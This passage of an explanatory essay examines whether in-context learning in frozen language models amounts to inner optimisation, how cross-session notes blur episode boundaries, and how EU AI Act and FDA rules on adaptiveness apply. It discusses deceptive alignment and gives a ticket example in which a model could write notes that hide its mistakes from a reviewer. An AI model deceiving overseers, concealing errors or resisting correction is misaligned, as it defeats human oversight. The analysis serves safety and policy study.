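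The reply has some force against the constructed attention layers. Their matrices compute the gradient of one particular loss, and that loss isn't stored separately where an engineer could replace it with another. Hubinger and colleagues' definition requires an explicitly represented objective, which these layers arguably lack. In their 2023 paper, von Oswald and colleagues use "mesa-optimizer" mainly to emphasise that the model acquired the procedure in training.

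Even if the name is right, the objective in these experiments, $L_t$, contains only states that the model has already read, so it is not a goal about the world. The model can lower $L_t$ by improving $\Phi$, but not by acting, because no action can change numbers already in the context. An objective such as reaching something red is different, because its score depends on what happens after the model acts. Such an objective might give a system reasons to influence people or resist correction, but fitting a curve to past data does not.

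The experiments therefore don't show that language models pursue goals of their own. But they weaken one argument for dismissing the possibility, which is that ordinary training is unlikely to produce an inner optimisation procedure.

### Where does an episode end?

In reinforcement learning, an episode is one run of a task from start to finish, after which the environment resets. A system whose objective covers only its current episode has no reason to give up reward now for reward in a later one. This would make it safer in one respect. Hubinger and colleagues describe a danger they call deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well in training only to avoid being modified, so that it can pursue a different objective later. This requires an objective that extends beyond the next update to the model's weights. They think such an objective is most likely to arise when training rewards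 it, for instance because actions in one episode permanently affect later ones.

In use, a frozen model has no weight updates to mark where one episode ends and the next begins. A session might seem a natural unit, but the boundary depends on what the program carries forward. Suppose a model answers support tickets and can write a note for later use. Writing the note takes effort, which lowers its chance of solving the current ticket by 10 percentage points, but the note raises its chance on each of the next ten by 5 points:

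| What counts as the episode | Expected gain from writing the note |
|---|---|
| The current ticket | $-0.1$ tickets |
| All eleven tickets, with notes carried forward | $10 \times 0.05 - 0.1 = 0.4$ tickets |

A system that optimizes only for its present episode writes the note in only one of the two cases. A useful note does no harm, but the same calculation could also lead it to write a note that helps the model hide its mistakes from a reviewer.

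A model that carries text forward can affect later tickets, but it may not take them into account when it acts. A model trained on single tickets might still treat each one separately, or it might treat the whole chain as one long task. An operator can't infer which it will do from the frozen weights or the length of the context, so this has to be tested with the notes in place.

Hubinger and colleagues also warn that memory lasting across episodes during training could let a model build on its earlier thinking faster than weight updates correct its objective. A frozen model receives no such corrections after release, so an operator who relies on short episodes has to control the notes, summaries and files that pass from one episode to the next.

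### Undoing a bad change

If something in a session has made a model behave badly, clearing the context and every saved copy or summary of it returns the model exactly to its starting state. But if the program reloads a memory file that contains the harmful text, the bad behavior comes back.

A reset also can't remove a fault in the weights, which will still be there with a fresh context. And it affects only the model, so clearing the context of the OpenAI model that published its results on GitHub would not have taken those results down.

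### Learning and adaptiveness in law

The European Union's AI Act defines an AI system as one that "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment", among other features. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) explains adaptiveness as a capacity for self-learning that lets a system's behaviour change during use, so the adapted system may give different results "for the same inputs".

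Whether in-context learning makes a model adaptive depends on what counts as the input. If the input is the whole context, a frozen model always gives the same probabilities for the same input and is not adaptive. If it is only the user's latest message, the model can adapt within minutes. The Commission also describes adaptiveness as discovering new patterns or relationships in data beyond the initial training, which fits a model that works out altered rules of arithmetic from its prompt. The answer doesn't affect whether the Act applies, because the word "may" in its definition of an AI system makes adaptiveness optional. The Commission's guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the Act's meaning.

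The Act's rules for high-risk systems that "continue to learn" after they reach the market matter more. High-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, have to pass a conformity assessment, a check that they meet the Act's requirements. A substantial modification can require a new assessment. Under Article 43, changes through continued learning don't count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and documented them at the first assessment. Recital 128, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, describes this learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out".

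That description doesn't mention weights. It seems to cover a recruiting tool that keeps a department's past decisions in its context and ranks new applicants differently as a result. A provider could object that the recital refers to changes to "the algorithm and the performance", and that only the performance has changed. If the objection succeeded, the provider would also lose the exemption for changes planned in advance.

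Under Article 15, providers of systems that continue to learn must reduce the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs. This feedback loop can occur without a change in the weights. If the recruiting tool writes an unfair note about one applicant and reads it when assessing the next, its output has directly become an input.

CERRE discusses a closely related case in which a personnel department uses the settings of such a tool to lower the cut-off for its shortlist. This may change the risks even though nobody has changed the code or the training data, and it isn't clear whether it counts as a substantial modification. In June 2026 the Commission was still preparing guidelines on the question, and lawmakers had agreed to postpone the high-risk rules to late 2027 or 2028. (Companies including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft supported or contributed to the series in which CERRE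 published the paper.) General-purpose chat systems raise a further difficulty because they usually have no initial assessment to compare a change with.

In a 2019 discussion paper on medical software, the US Food and Drug Administration called an algorithm "locked" if it gives the same result each time for the same input and does not change with use, and "adaptive" if it changes its behaviour through a defined learning process. A program that reads each X-ray separately with fixed weights is locked. A language model with fixed weights may read the same X-ray differently once a radiologist's corrections are in its context. Whether it is still locked depends on whether those corrections count as part of the input.
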